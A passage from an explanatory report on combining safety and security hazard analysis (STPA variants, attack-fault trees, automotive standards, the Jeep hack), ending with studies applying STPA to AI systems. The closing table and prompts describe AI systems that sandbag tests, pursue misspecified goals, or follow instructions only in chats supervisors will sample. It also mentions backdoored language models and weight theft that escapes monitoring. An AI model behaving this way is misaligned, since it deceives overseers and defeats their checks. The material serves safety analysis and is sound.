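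Yu et al. trace this blind spot to two features of the control structure. First, its arrows represent commands, not the channels that carry them. In a cooling system, analysts ask when "increase the water flow" would be unsafe, but not who could intercept the message. Second, the diagram omits whatever plays no part in control. When a car receives a software update, analysts using STPA-Sec would consider whether it might accept an illegitimate request or lose a valid response, but the method would not lead them directly to someone secretly recording the exchange.

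A leak can also make a later attack possible. Suppose a thief copies the secret code of a digital car key on Monday and uses it to drive the car away on Friday. On Monday every command is correct and the car works normally. By Friday the car cannot distinguish the thief's command from the owner's, and the best chance to prevent the theft has passed.

Adding disclosure to the list of losses is not enough, since the boat team had listed "loss of information" from the start. In the drone wargame, both teams also wrote hazards about information. Blue's included transmitting information over an insecure channel and releasing it to an unauthorised party. Analysts can derive unsafe control actions from such hazards in the normal way, for example "the agent sends a report when the channel is not encrypted". STPA-Sec can therefore deal with leaks caused by a controller's actions. Silent copying from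 a cable or disk is harder to find, because analysts will consider it only if their diagram includes that cable or disk.

Yu et al. propose STPA-DFSec to solve this. It keeps the general sequence of STPA but uses a structure based on data flow. Its general list of losses includes non-physical property, such as sensitive information and reputation, as well as life, physical property and the environment. Yu et al. analysed a digital car key with both STPA-DFSec and STPA-Sec and found that STPA-DFSec led more directly to problems with information. As with most of the other fixes, only its inventors have compared it with another method, and only on one system.

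They also criticise the boat study for deriving its data flow diagram from the control structure, because anything missing from the control structure will be missing from the diagram too. The objection is fair for the diagram used to find the five threats, but it applies less to the later one, to which Torkildson and colleagues added links with no direct role in control.

For AI developers, the blind spot matters most for model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The original keeps working as before, so its users notice nothing. A control structure that contains only the users, the model, its tools and its supervisors would not include a backup server from which a thief could copy the weights.

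User data can be stolen with or without an action by the AI agent. If an agent includes a customer's medical record in a web search, that action is unsafe in the circumstances, and analysts can find it in the third step of STPA. If an employee copies the same record from a disk, the agent has taken no action for analysts to find. To cover both cases, a developer would need a data flow diagram that shows every place where weights and user data are kept or sent, who can read them there, and who would notice an unauthorised copy.

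The developer would also need to define exposure itself as a hazard, for example "an unauthorised person can read the weights". Engineers can correct that state before a theft, but they have far fewer options afterwards because the developer cannot send commands to the stolen copy or receive feedback from it.

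## Which other methods put faults and attacks in one model?

Analysts who use STPA-Sec look at commands first and at individual faults and attacks last. In most other co-analysis methods, analysts work directly with faults and attacks. They list events such as a jammed valve or a stolen password and work out which of them, alone or together, are enough to cause harm. The most common tool for this is a tree diagram.

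### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures can cause an accident. According to Stoelinga and colleagues, Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study a ballistic missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top and its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stops at events that need no further explanation, which are called leaves.

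A gate connects each event to the causes below it. An AND gate requires all the causes to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. In the locked-door example, the family cannot escape if the house is on fire AND the door is locked.

An attack tree has the same structure as a fault tree, but its top event is an attacker's goal and its leaves are the attacker's steps. For example, a burglar can enter a house by walking through an unlocked door OR by forcing a locked one. The forerunner of attack trees appeared in 1991, thirty years after fault trees. The gates look the same in both, but the usual rules for calculating probabilities at an OR gate differ.

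Analysts use a tree to find its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of leaves that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every leaf in it is necessary. Fire and a locked door form a minimal cut set for the trapped family. A minimal cut set with one leaf is a single point of failure, which designers try to eliminate.

### Joining the trees

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to combine fault trees and attack trees. In the simplest, which dates from 2009, analysts attach an attack tree to any leaf event in a fault tree that an attacker could cause. In an attack-fault tree, they can mix faults and attack steps anywhere in the tree.

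Suppose that a chemical tank has a controller that regulates the pressure and a mechanical relief valve that lets gas out if the pressure gets too high. A small attack-fault tree for this tank might look like this:

- The tank bursts (AND)
  - The relief valve jams shut (fault)
  - The pressure rises too high (OR)
    - The pressure controller fails (fault)
    - An intruder raises the pressure (AND)
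      - The intruder gets into the control network (attack step)
      - The intruder changes the pressure setting (attack step)

Let V stand for the jammed valve, C for the failed controller, N for entry to the network and S for the changed setting. The tank bursts if V AND (C OR (N AND S)). Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives two minimal cut sets, {V, C} and {V, N, S}. The first is purely accidental, and the second is a mixed pathway because the intruder can burst the tank only if the valve has also jammed. A security team working alone might dismiss this intruder because the valve would release the pressure, while a safety team might tolerate a sticky valve because the controller normally keeps the pressure low.

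The tree also helps analysts judge a change to the design. If engineers replaced the mechanical valve with an electronic one on the same network, an intruder might be able to hold it shut. The analysts would add that step as an alternative to the jammed valve, and the tree would then have a minimal cut set of only attack steps.

Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) add defences to the diagram in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*. Their introductory example has four minimal cut sets and two defences. One defence eliminates three of the cut sets. The other blocks the fourth, which combines a component failure with an attack, but only while a further component works. The fourth cut set therefore grows from two events to three, because that component must now fail as well.

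They then applied the method to a cloud service for satellite ground stations that an Argentine company was developing. They list 22 minimal cut sets, six of which have no effective defence. They single out one set as mixing faults and attacks; it combines a password, a user name and an event labelled "HE", presumably human error. But they also list "HE" alone as sufficient to cause the failure, so the larger set isn't minimal unless the label covers two different events. If it doesn't, the list contains a mistake. The case shows that engineers can draw such a tree for a real product, but it is weak evidence that the tree revealed a mixed pathway.

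### Sequences, probabilities and consequences

The intruder has to enter the tank's network before changing the setting, but an ordinary AND gate does not represent the order of events. Attack-fault trees therefore include gates that trigger only if events happen in a given order.

Boolean-driven Markov processes represent sequences in more detail. Each leaf becomes a small model with several modes. A pump may switch from working to failed at one average rate and back, once repaired, at another. An attack step may be idle, under way or successful. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current modes, not on how the system reached them. Analysts can draw a trigger from one event to another so that, for example, the attempt to change the pressure setting starts only once the intruder is inside the network. Software can then calculate the average time an attack takes to succeed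 and list the most likely sequences.

A Bayesian network replaces the gates with tables of probabilities. In the tank's tree, high pressure and a jammed valve always cause a burst, and high pressure alone never does. In a Bayesian network, the chance of a burst could be 90% in the first case and 5% in the second. The network can also represent one event that affects safety and security in opposite ways, such as locking a door. Kolb and colleagues note that the logic is easier to see in a tree than in a Bayesian network, where readers have to look for it in the tables. The tables also grow quickly. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and reliable figures may not exist for any of them.

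A bow-tie diagram puts the hazardous event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and its possible outcomes on the right. For the tank, the outcomes might distinguish a burst in an empty building from one during a shift. In the version that includes attacks, analysts attach attack trees to the leaves of the fault tree. They give each cut set two likelihood levels, one for safety and one for security, so that they don't have to rate accidents and attacks on the same scale.

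### Tables of failures and threats

Some methods use tables instead of diagrams. Failure mode, vulnerability and effects analysis (FMVEA) extends FMEA, which the students in the Stuttgart experiment used. Analysts list how each component could fail and how someone could attack it. For each entry, they record the effect, its severity and the possible causes, including any vulnerabilities and the people who might exploit them.

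Chockalingam and colleagues describe how FMVEA rates an attack. Analysts score the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily an attacker can reach the system, and how unusual the system is. They add the four scores and multiply the total by the severity to get a risk number. For example, scores of 2, 1, 2 and 1 with a severity of 3 give a risk number of 6 × 3 = 18. Engineers have applied FMVEA to wireless updates for cars and to train control, among other systems. Its table is easy to extend, but an analyst who examines components one by one may put the jammed valve and the forged pressure setting in separate rows and never consider them together.

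SAHARA, short for Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment, comes from the car industry. Analysts first analyse safety hazards in the conventional way. They then use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service, to look for attacks. They rate each threat by the resources and knowledge it requires and by how critical its effects would be. If a threat is serious enough to violate a safety goal, they include it in the safety analysis.

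This filter shortens the safety engineers' list, but it depends on the security engineers' ratings. If the security engineers score a threat as minor because they don't know about a weak relief valve, the safety engineers may never see that threat. Johnson and Kelly add that SAHARA takes a lot of time and people.

### Separating an error's effect from its cause

Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, propose a different way to merge faults and attacks. In their method, Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors (SAFE), analysts classify an error by its immediate effect on a component and deal with its cause separately. For example, a message may reach a controller late because the network is busy or because an intruder has delayed it. The effect on the controller is the same, so the analysts need to work out the consequences only once. The classification combines fault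 categories from earlier hazard analyses with an adversary model that security researchers had long used.

Like STPA-Sec, SAFE sets intent aside at first, but it does so for each component and not only for the system's commands, which makes the analysis easier to divide among teams. As in the Stuxnet example, the cause matters again when engineers choose a remedy, because extra network capacity would relieve ordinary congestion but might not stop an intruder.

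### What the surveys found

Researchers have invented many of these methods but tested few thoroughly. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, a survey published in 2020, covers 68, most of them proposed after 2013. Other surveys list far fewer because they use narrower criteria. Chockalingam and colleagues found seven, of which four had been applied in transport, two in power and utilities, and one in the chemical industry. Stoelinga and colleagues considered only methods based on formal models or diagrams, which excluded FMVEA and SAHARA, and found ten. Kolb and colleagues, from the same group, later raised the total to fourteen.

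Six of the ten methods in the shorter survey combine fault trees with attack trees, as do seven of the fourteen in the longer one. None has a new kind of gate or symbol designed for interactions between safety and security. Only three of the ten, attack-fault trees, Boolean-driven Markov processes and Bayesian networks, could express without modification all four relations that the researchers distinguish between safety and security: conflict, mutual reinforcement, dependence and independence. In the longer survey five methods could, but the two additions, Alloy and Event-B, are general languages for specifying systems, so they are little evidence of progress in co-analysis itself.

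Neither survey found a large case study. The largest tree-based example in the longer survey had 24 gates and described an oil pipeline. The survey appeared in a journal two years later as *Model-Based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that large case studies were "still missing".

More recent reviews report a lot of research but no decisive test. *From antagonisms to synergies*, a review of 213 publications, found a sharp rise in research and a growing variety of models, but concluded that the relations between safety and security were still poorly understood. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 approaches. Most merged existing methods and relied on experts' judgement, and only three could reassess risks while a system was running. Sun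 and colleagues also cite a comparison between STPA-based methods and one that traces uncontrolled flows of energy and information. The two approaches were about equally complete and took similar effort, so a control structure may not be the only good starting point.

Software can now produce much larger trees. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, built a program that adds known software vulnerabilities to a hand-drawn fault tree. In a test on a laboratory drone, the program expanded a fault tree for injury to a person from 33 nodes and 9 gates to 1,845 nodes and 814 gates. The whole process took about 15 minutes.

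This shows that the program is fast, but not that its results are accurate. It relied partly on text searches that can match irrelevant vulnerabilities, and models of this size are "rather unrealistic", according to Pekaric and colleagues. The program also adds only publicly recorded vulnerabilities unless someone enters others by hand. Of the seven experts they surveyed, five were neutral about the practical relevance of the combined trees. One doubted the calculated risks because many successful attacks never enter the records. Nobody has yet shown on a large real system that a joint tree finds important dangers that separate trees miss, so the gap that Kolb and colleagues identified remains.

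### Trees compared with control structures

Trees are better than control structures at representing combinations of events. The PyPI incident required both an internet connection left open by accident and a model that chose to attack. An AND gate shows that preventing either would have prevented the incident. Analysts can also use suitable gates to show that the connection had to be open before the attack. If they have suitable data, they can calculate probabilities, which STPA does not provide. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) looks for the best trade-offs between safety and security measures, keeping them separate instead of combining them into a single figure.

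Feedback is harder to represent because an event in a tree can't be one of its own causes. In the tank, the controller's action changes the pressure, and the new pressure reading determines the next action. An analyst can add a leaf for "the reading arrives late", but the tree doesn't show how successive corrections based on late readings could make the pressure swing further each time. Pekaric and colleagues also point out that attack-fault trees cannot represent a system's state. They partly solve this by generating a new tree when the drone's components or data flows change.

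Organisational causes raise another problem, because the standard calculations assume that leaves are independent and poor management can make several of them more likely at once. Suppose one plant in ten is badly run. Each badly run plant has a 1 in 10 chance of a jammed valve and, independently, a 1 in 10 chance of an intrusion, while well-run plants have neither. Across all plants, each event has a probability of 1 in 100, so an analyst who assumes independence would expect both in 1 plant in 10,000. The true figure is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The analyst could add "bad management" to the tree as a shared cause, but would have to think of it first. A control structure that includes the managers and the regulator gives analysts a reason to ask who should have noticed the neglected valve and what information reached them.

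Teams can use the two together. Kolb and colleagues regard STAMP as a way to find safety and security problems, and suggest that it can help people build a separate model to document how those problems interact. For the tank, analysts could use STPA to discover that nobody checks whether the relief valve still opens, then add a jammed valve to a tree to see which attacks it would make dangerous.

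## How does the car industry link its safety and cybersecurity standards?

Carmakers keep their safety and cybersecurity analyses separate and exchange the results, so their industry is the main working example of the approach that Johnson and Kelly favour. Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide up the causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO/SAE 21434, developed jointly with the engineers' association SAE International, covers attacks on them. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but can't cope with a situation, including one caused by a driver misusing them.

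An unwanted full-braking command at motorway speed could fall under any of the three. A controller fault could produce the command, an intruder could forge it, or the recognition software could mistake a bridge's shadow for a stationary lorry.

### The 2015 recall

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway in St Louis. They got in through the entertainment system and disabled the accelerator. At low speeds they could also apply the brakes or stop them from working. A few days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software.

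The controllers that drove the car obeyed correctly formatted messages and had not broken down. The edition of ISO 26262 then in force, from 2011, gave engineers little reason to ask who might have sent such messages. The second edition, which includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), lists "references to cyber-security" among its main changes.

SAE published a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles, J3061, in January 2016. Its committee had started work before the Jeep demonstration, and the recall made that work more urgent. The guidebook took its sequence of activities from ISO 26262. Companies could run the safety and security processes together, or separately with agreed points of contact. ISO/SAE 21434 replaced the guidebook in 2021.

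### Rating a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in the design. They take one vehicle function, such as emergency braking, and ask how it could malfunction. They then pair each malfunction with a driving situation, because a fault that is harmless in one situation may be deadly in another. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road.

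The engineers rate each pairing for severity, exposure and controllability. A team might rate unwanted full braking on a busy motorway like this:

| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) | S3 | A lorry may hit the car from behind at high speed |
| Exposure | E0 (almost inconceivable) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time) | E4 | Many people spend much of their driving time on busy motorways |
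| Controllability | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% of people could avoid harm) | C3 | The driver can't release the brakes, and the lorry driver has little time to react |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest. ISO 26262 lists the combinations in a table, but adding the digits gives the same answer if none is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The braking example scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D.

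The result depends on the team's judgement. If the team decided that another vehicle follows dangerously close for only 1% to 10% of driving time, exposure would fall to E3 and the level to C. The team could also change the design, for example by limiting hard emergency braking to a moment, which might make the event easier to control.

Exposure measures how often the car is in the dangerous situation. The likelihood of the fault isn't used to set the level. Instead, the level determines how much effort engineers must put into making the fault unlikely. At level D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. Software has no such failure rate, so the standard calls for stricter methods of development and testing.

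The team also writes a safety goal, such as "the system must not brake fully without a valid reason", and level D continues to apply to that goal in the detailed design. Like a constraint in STPA, a safety goal describes required behaviour without specifying the technical solution.

### Rating an attack

The corresponding procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Analysts first list the assets, or things worth protecting, such as the braking command, a cryptographic key or the driver's personal data. They then write damage scenarios. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines a damage scenario as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user".

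The analysts rate the impact of each scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. For unwanted braking, they might rate the safety impact as severe because people could die, and the operational impact as severe because the car has lost normal use of its brakes. They might rate the financial impact as major because the owner may lose the car, and the privacy impact as negligible. A stolen record of someone's journeys would get very different ratings, and a HARA would not include it.

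Next, the analysts work out attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions that could cause the damage. In one path to the braking scenario, an attacker gets into the entertainment system through the mobile network, moves from there to the car's internal network, and sends a forged braking command.

They then rate each path's attack feasibility, which is how easy the attack would be. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the four levels in terms of effort, with high feasibility meaning low effort.

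It also traces the most detailed method for setting the level to ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Analysts give harder attacks more points, based on the time an attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and the attacker's window of opportunity.

The points can change quickly. Suppose that a team of experts needs more than six months to develop the remote braking attack and then publishes the details. In the example scheme annexed to ISO/SAE 21434, the scores for the original team and for a later imitator might be:

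| Factor | Original team | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 28 | 4 |
| Attack feasibility | Very low (25 or more) | High (13 or less) |

Finally, the analysts combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example table, a severe impact gives a value of 2 when feasibility is very low and 5 when it is high. Publication alone would therefore raise the braking attack's risk value from 2 to 5.

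The feasibility rating also depends on the method used. ISO/SAE 21434 allows a simpler method based on how close the attacker has to get. Under this method, any attack over a long-distance network has high feasibility, so the braking attack would have been rated high from the start. Neither method's rating is a probability, and whether either can be compared with a failure rate is a separate problem.

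If the company decides to reduce the risk, the analysts write a cybersecurity goal, such as "protect the braking command against forgery". If the risk value is 1, the company may skip much of the ISO standard's detailed development work.

### What the two analyses exchange

Security analysts take their safety severity ratings from the part of ISO 26262 that contains the HARA. This part is the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434, meaning the only other document that users must apply. An S3 in the HARA becomes a severe safety impact in the TARA. The safety goals also help analysts decide which of the thousands of messages in a car most need protection.

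Security analysts may in turn discover hazards that the safety team overlooked. A guide from the German car industry's quality management centre, VDA QMC (2025), lists a completed HARA among the inputs to a TARA and advises companies to add any missing hazards to the HARA afterwards.

One such hazard is many cars braking at once. Suppose a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, or 400 million hours altogether. If random faults occurred at the level D limit, about four cars a year would brake dangerously, at unrelated times and places. An intruder with a working remote attack might make thousands brake in the same minute.

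Attackers can also undermine the exposure rating. If full braking is dangerous on a kind of icy bend that drivers rarely meet, the safety team might choose E1. With S3 and C3, the total is 7, which gives only level A. But an attacker who can follow the car's position can wait until it reaches such a bend to trigger full braking.

Neither team's usual remedies would be enough alone. Safety engineers add a checksum and a counter to important messages so the receiver can detect corrupted or missing data, but an intruder who knows the format can calculate a correct checksum. Security engineers add a cryptographic code that proves which controller sent the message, but a faulty controller can attach a valid code to a wrong command. The braking system therefore needs the code to stop forgeries and an independent check that there is a reason to brake.

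### Harm without a fault or an attack

In the bridge shadow case, the camera, network and brakes all work as specified and nobody has interfered with them. ISO 26262 doesn't apply, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) limits it to malfunctions and excludes "the nominal performance" of the electronics. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), does apply, because it covers hazards caused by inadequate specifications or performance (ISO, 2022).

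In a SOTIF analysis, engineers look for a weakness in the function and a condition that triggers it. For example, the recognition software might have been trained on too few pictures of bridges in low sunlight, and a sunny evening triggers the weakness. The engineers try to find as many dangerous situations as possible through analysis, simulation and road tests, then improve the function or restrict when it can operate. VDA QMC notes that the method gives no numerical risk, relies heavily on assumptions about the surroundings, and may produce inconsistent results because projects interpret the standard differently.

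ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that predictably results from human behaviour. For example, a driver may read messages while the car steers itself, although the manual requires constant attention. If the software then fails to recognise a stationary lorry, the crash results from both the driver's inattention and the software's limits. This is the closest automotive counterpart to a mixed pathway. Engineers can address both causes, for instance by adding a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

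The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The boundary between feature abuse and foreseeable misuse is hard to draw. For example, some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand on it. This looks like abuse because it is deliberate and against the instructions, but it is common enough to be predictable, so it could also count as foreseeable misuse.

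The cybersecurity standard may not cover the weight either. ISO defines an attacker broadly, as anyone who carries out an attack path, but describes the analysis as a search for actions by people "with malicious intent". A driver who uses the weight to rest his arms has no such intent. Unless someone at the company is responsible for such cases, each team can reasonably leave them to another.

Safety and security teams can also miss attacks that exploit a known limit of the software. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the car may brake even though no one has broken into its network. The SOTIF team knows which images confuse the software but can exclude attacks from its analysis. Attacks are left to the security team, which may not know about these images. The teams therefore need to exchange their lists of triggering conditions, as well as hazards and threats.

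ISO/SAE 21434 is better at covering carelessness that helps an attacker. Its examples of weaknesses include misuse and inadequate user training, so analysts can consider a mechanic who leaves a wireless diagnostic device plugged into a customer's car.

### Requirements to communicate

The second edition of ISO 26262 added a requirement for communication between functional safety and related disciplines. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* describes the requirement as aimed primarily at cybersecurity. An annex offers guidance on how functional safety and cybersecurity might interact, but ISO classes it as informative, so a company can comply with the standard without following the guidance.

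ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires companies to set up communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines. It suggests examples of what they could exchange, including threat scenarios and hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals, and conflicting requirements, but companies decide what to exchange and when. BSI's *PAS 11281:2018* (2018), a British code of practice for connected vehicles, also consists of recommendations.

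UN Regulation 155 legally requires manufacturers to operate a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to a vehicle type before they can obtain approval to sell it. The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not use it. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply. The regulation does not prescribe how the results of the cybersecurity risk assessment should be used in a HARA.

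Companies that want a common starting point can use STPA. In its guide, VDA QMC recommends using STPA results to supplement ISO 26262, SOTIF and cybersecurity analyses. It also warns that documenting an STPA takes much longer than documenting a traditional analysis. Johnson and Kelly cite a hybrid car battery study by Schmittner and colleagues, in which STPA-Sec was most useful while the design was still a concept and could not by itself meet all the needs of a joint safety and security argument.

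### AI in vehicles and the next editions

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ideas from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 helps engineers deal with problems such as unsuitable training data and outputs that are wrong even though the hardware and code work. It mainly covers trained components with a fixed task, such as recognising pedestrians, so it is less useful for an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

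ISO is also revising the three main standards:

| Standard | Current edition | Next edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Expected in the second quarter of 2028 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, 2021 | Expected in the second quarter of 2029 |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Full draft expected in late 2028 |

These dates come from the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), and they may slip. In January 2024, the testing company UL still expected the new ISO 26262 in 2027. By March 2026, its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, had only reached a second working draft.

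According to UL (2024), the third edition of ISO 26262 will have to agree with ISO/PAS 8800 and will include new guidance on training data. Omnex lists gaps that the committees still need to close, including machine learning validation, confusion when control passes between car and driver, and risk assessment while the car is moving.

The cybersecurity standard will change less. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, presented in December 2025 by John Krzeszewski, who helps lead the joint working group, sets out plans to keep the existing scope and structure and add guidance and examples (Krzeszewski, 2025). Systems outside the vehicle will remain outside the standard. Companies may still consider them, and have good reason to, because an intruder who controls the server that distributes software updates could reach every car that accepts updates from it.

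### The industrial counterpart

Factories and chemical plants have a comparable pair of standards, IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC TR 63069 in 2019 to explain how to use them together. Under its guidance, safety and security teams carry out separate assessments, and each makes sure that its measures do not weaken the other's. Security engineers establish a protected environment, and safety engineers may then assume that the protection works. This simplifies the safety analysis, but the result is only as reliable as that assumption. If intruders get through, the safety engineers can no longer treat failures as independent.

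### Evidence from practice

Little public evidence exists on how well the exchange works in the car industry. The Jeep case shows what a malfunction analysis can miss, but it happened before most of the links existed, so we can't tell from it whether they would have helped. Piatek (2025) tried a joint "CyberSafety" process on real active safety systems and reports significantly less risk and less analysis work. This is encouraging, but Piatek developed and evaluated the process in the same doctoral thesis.

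Industry guidance describes several practical obstacles. A carmaker often performs the HARA itself, which VDA QMC says can limit its influence on the supplier's software. Suppliers may use different methods, rating criteria and software tools, and may withhold details to protect their intellectual property. The supplier of a braking controller might therefore receive a safety goal and an integrity level without the reasoning behind them. In December 2025, Krzeszewski was still looking for volunteers for an SAE group whose tasks include a common format for companies to exchange threat analyses.

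Another problem is that companies update the two analyses at different times. VDA QMC describes the TARA as a "living analysis" that companies must revisit after software updates, design changes and new threats. Engineers update a HARA mainly when the design changes or they find another hazard. If a newly published attack makes a braking hazard easier to cause, someone has to notice that the safety argument depends on the old assessment. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) says that repeating the TARA by hand is also becoming impractical as vehicles grow more complex, and presents software to automate much of it.

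ISO/SAE 21434 requires an independent audit of a company's cybersecurity processes, and a new edition of the audit guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, is in the approval phase. An auditor can check that the safety and security teams have a communication channel and use it, but can't easily tell whether they missed a hazard. A trial like the one EPRI ran on a nuclear plant design would be more informative. Several pairs of teams could analyse a braking system whose history of faults and attacks is known but withheld from them, with some pairs sharing results and the others working separately.

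## What has STPA found when applied to AI systems?

Researchers first applied STPA to single-task AI systems, such as a medical alarm. Since 2025 they have also analysed agents that write code, read private messages and send emails. In almost all of these studies, analysts work from documents and interviews to list ways a loss could happen. They rarely have the data to check whether it does.

### Systems with one task

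In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three machine learning systems. The first warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The second adjusts a diabetes patient's insulin dose without human approval. The third generates pictures from text, and film-makers use it to sketch scenes. The lead author met the developers of the medical systems, interviewed eight people about the image generator and held a workshop with 15 participants. She then followed the STPA handbook and drew three control structures for each system.

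The sepsis alarm could prove acceptably accurate when tested alone, yet a doctor who trusts it too much or misreads it could still make the wrong diagnosis. The researchers also had to decide whether the alarm controls the doctors. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it only gives them feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them and the diagram has to show a command.

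The analysis of the image generator identified 47 unsafe control actions: 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the image model with its safety filters, and 9 in using the finished tool. Many involved poor coordination. For example, if the team that sets safety requirements is overloaded and delivers them late, the product team may use outdated filters and let harmful pictures into the training data. Testing only the finished model might reveal harmful pictures without showing that late requirements led to them.

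Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA in two main ways. They counted loss of privacy and creativity alongside death and injury. They also added a cause that analysts of older machinery seldom had to consider. Retraining, an update or a new use can change what a system can do, and safeguards for the earlier version may no longer be enough. *RL-STPA* (2026) deals with a related difficulty in systems that learn by trial and error. In older machinery, the steps of STPA correspond to components that engineers designed, but in these systems the control rule is a trained neural network.

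The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards with experts and against published research. These checks make the hazards more credible, but they also mean some were already well documented. None of the three systems was an AI agent.

An earlier study, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), combined accidental and deliberate causes. It examined a program that the Aerospace Corporation, where Crombie and Byrne worked, used to find shared risks in managers' weekly reports. The hazards they listed included managers leaving out bad news and a hidden "backdoor" in a freely available language model. They drew 13 control structures and wrote 155 loss scenarios, from which they derived more than 100 countermeasures. These totals partly reflect the procedure, since the analysts wrote three standard scenarios for each control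 structure (39 in all), so a long list is not evidence that a system is dangerous or that the analysis was good.

### Prompts for AI-specific causes

Analysts new to AI may not know which causes to look for when they write loss scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for them, similar to the guide words that Schmittner and colleagues had written for attacks. The paper is about loss of control, in which people can no longer keep an AI system within safe limits.

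Barrett and colleagues considered a simple control loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI model. They asked how an advanced AI model could make each part of the loop fail, from the supervisors' decision rule and process model to the actuator and sensor.

Their prompts for the process model cover false beliefs that supervisors may have about the AI. For example, developers may intend to train a system for one goal but reward a slightly different one. If the system would behave the same way in tests under either goal, supervisors will believe it has the intended one until the two conflict. Supervisors may also underestimate the system's abilities because it deliberately performed badly in tests, or overestimate them and give it work it can't do.

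Other prompts concern the supervisors' decisions. Supervisors may relax a safeguard because there has been no accident, even though they were only lucky. They may also be too slow, since an AI system can act faster than a person can respond.

Barrett and colleagues tested the prompts on a hypothetical case in which a national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats and flag those in which someone seems to be planning a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare them with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change its search terms or take it out of operation.

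| Part of the loop | AI-specific cause | Example from the chat-monitoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' decision rule | People depend too much on the AI to correct it or switch it off | Supervisors keep using the agent's results although it keeps making mistakes |
| Supervisors' process model | People have outdated beliefs about what the AI does | Supervisors do not realise that the agent misses more threats since plotters adopted a new code |
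| Actuator | A command takes effect too late | Testing and approval delay an update, and the agent misses threats in the meantime |
| Monitored system | The AI ranks its goals differently from its supervisors | The agent learned in training to value privacy, so it does not flag chats if this would identify the people in them |
| Sensor | The AI gives misleading information | The agent predicts which chats supervisors will sample and follows instructions only in those |

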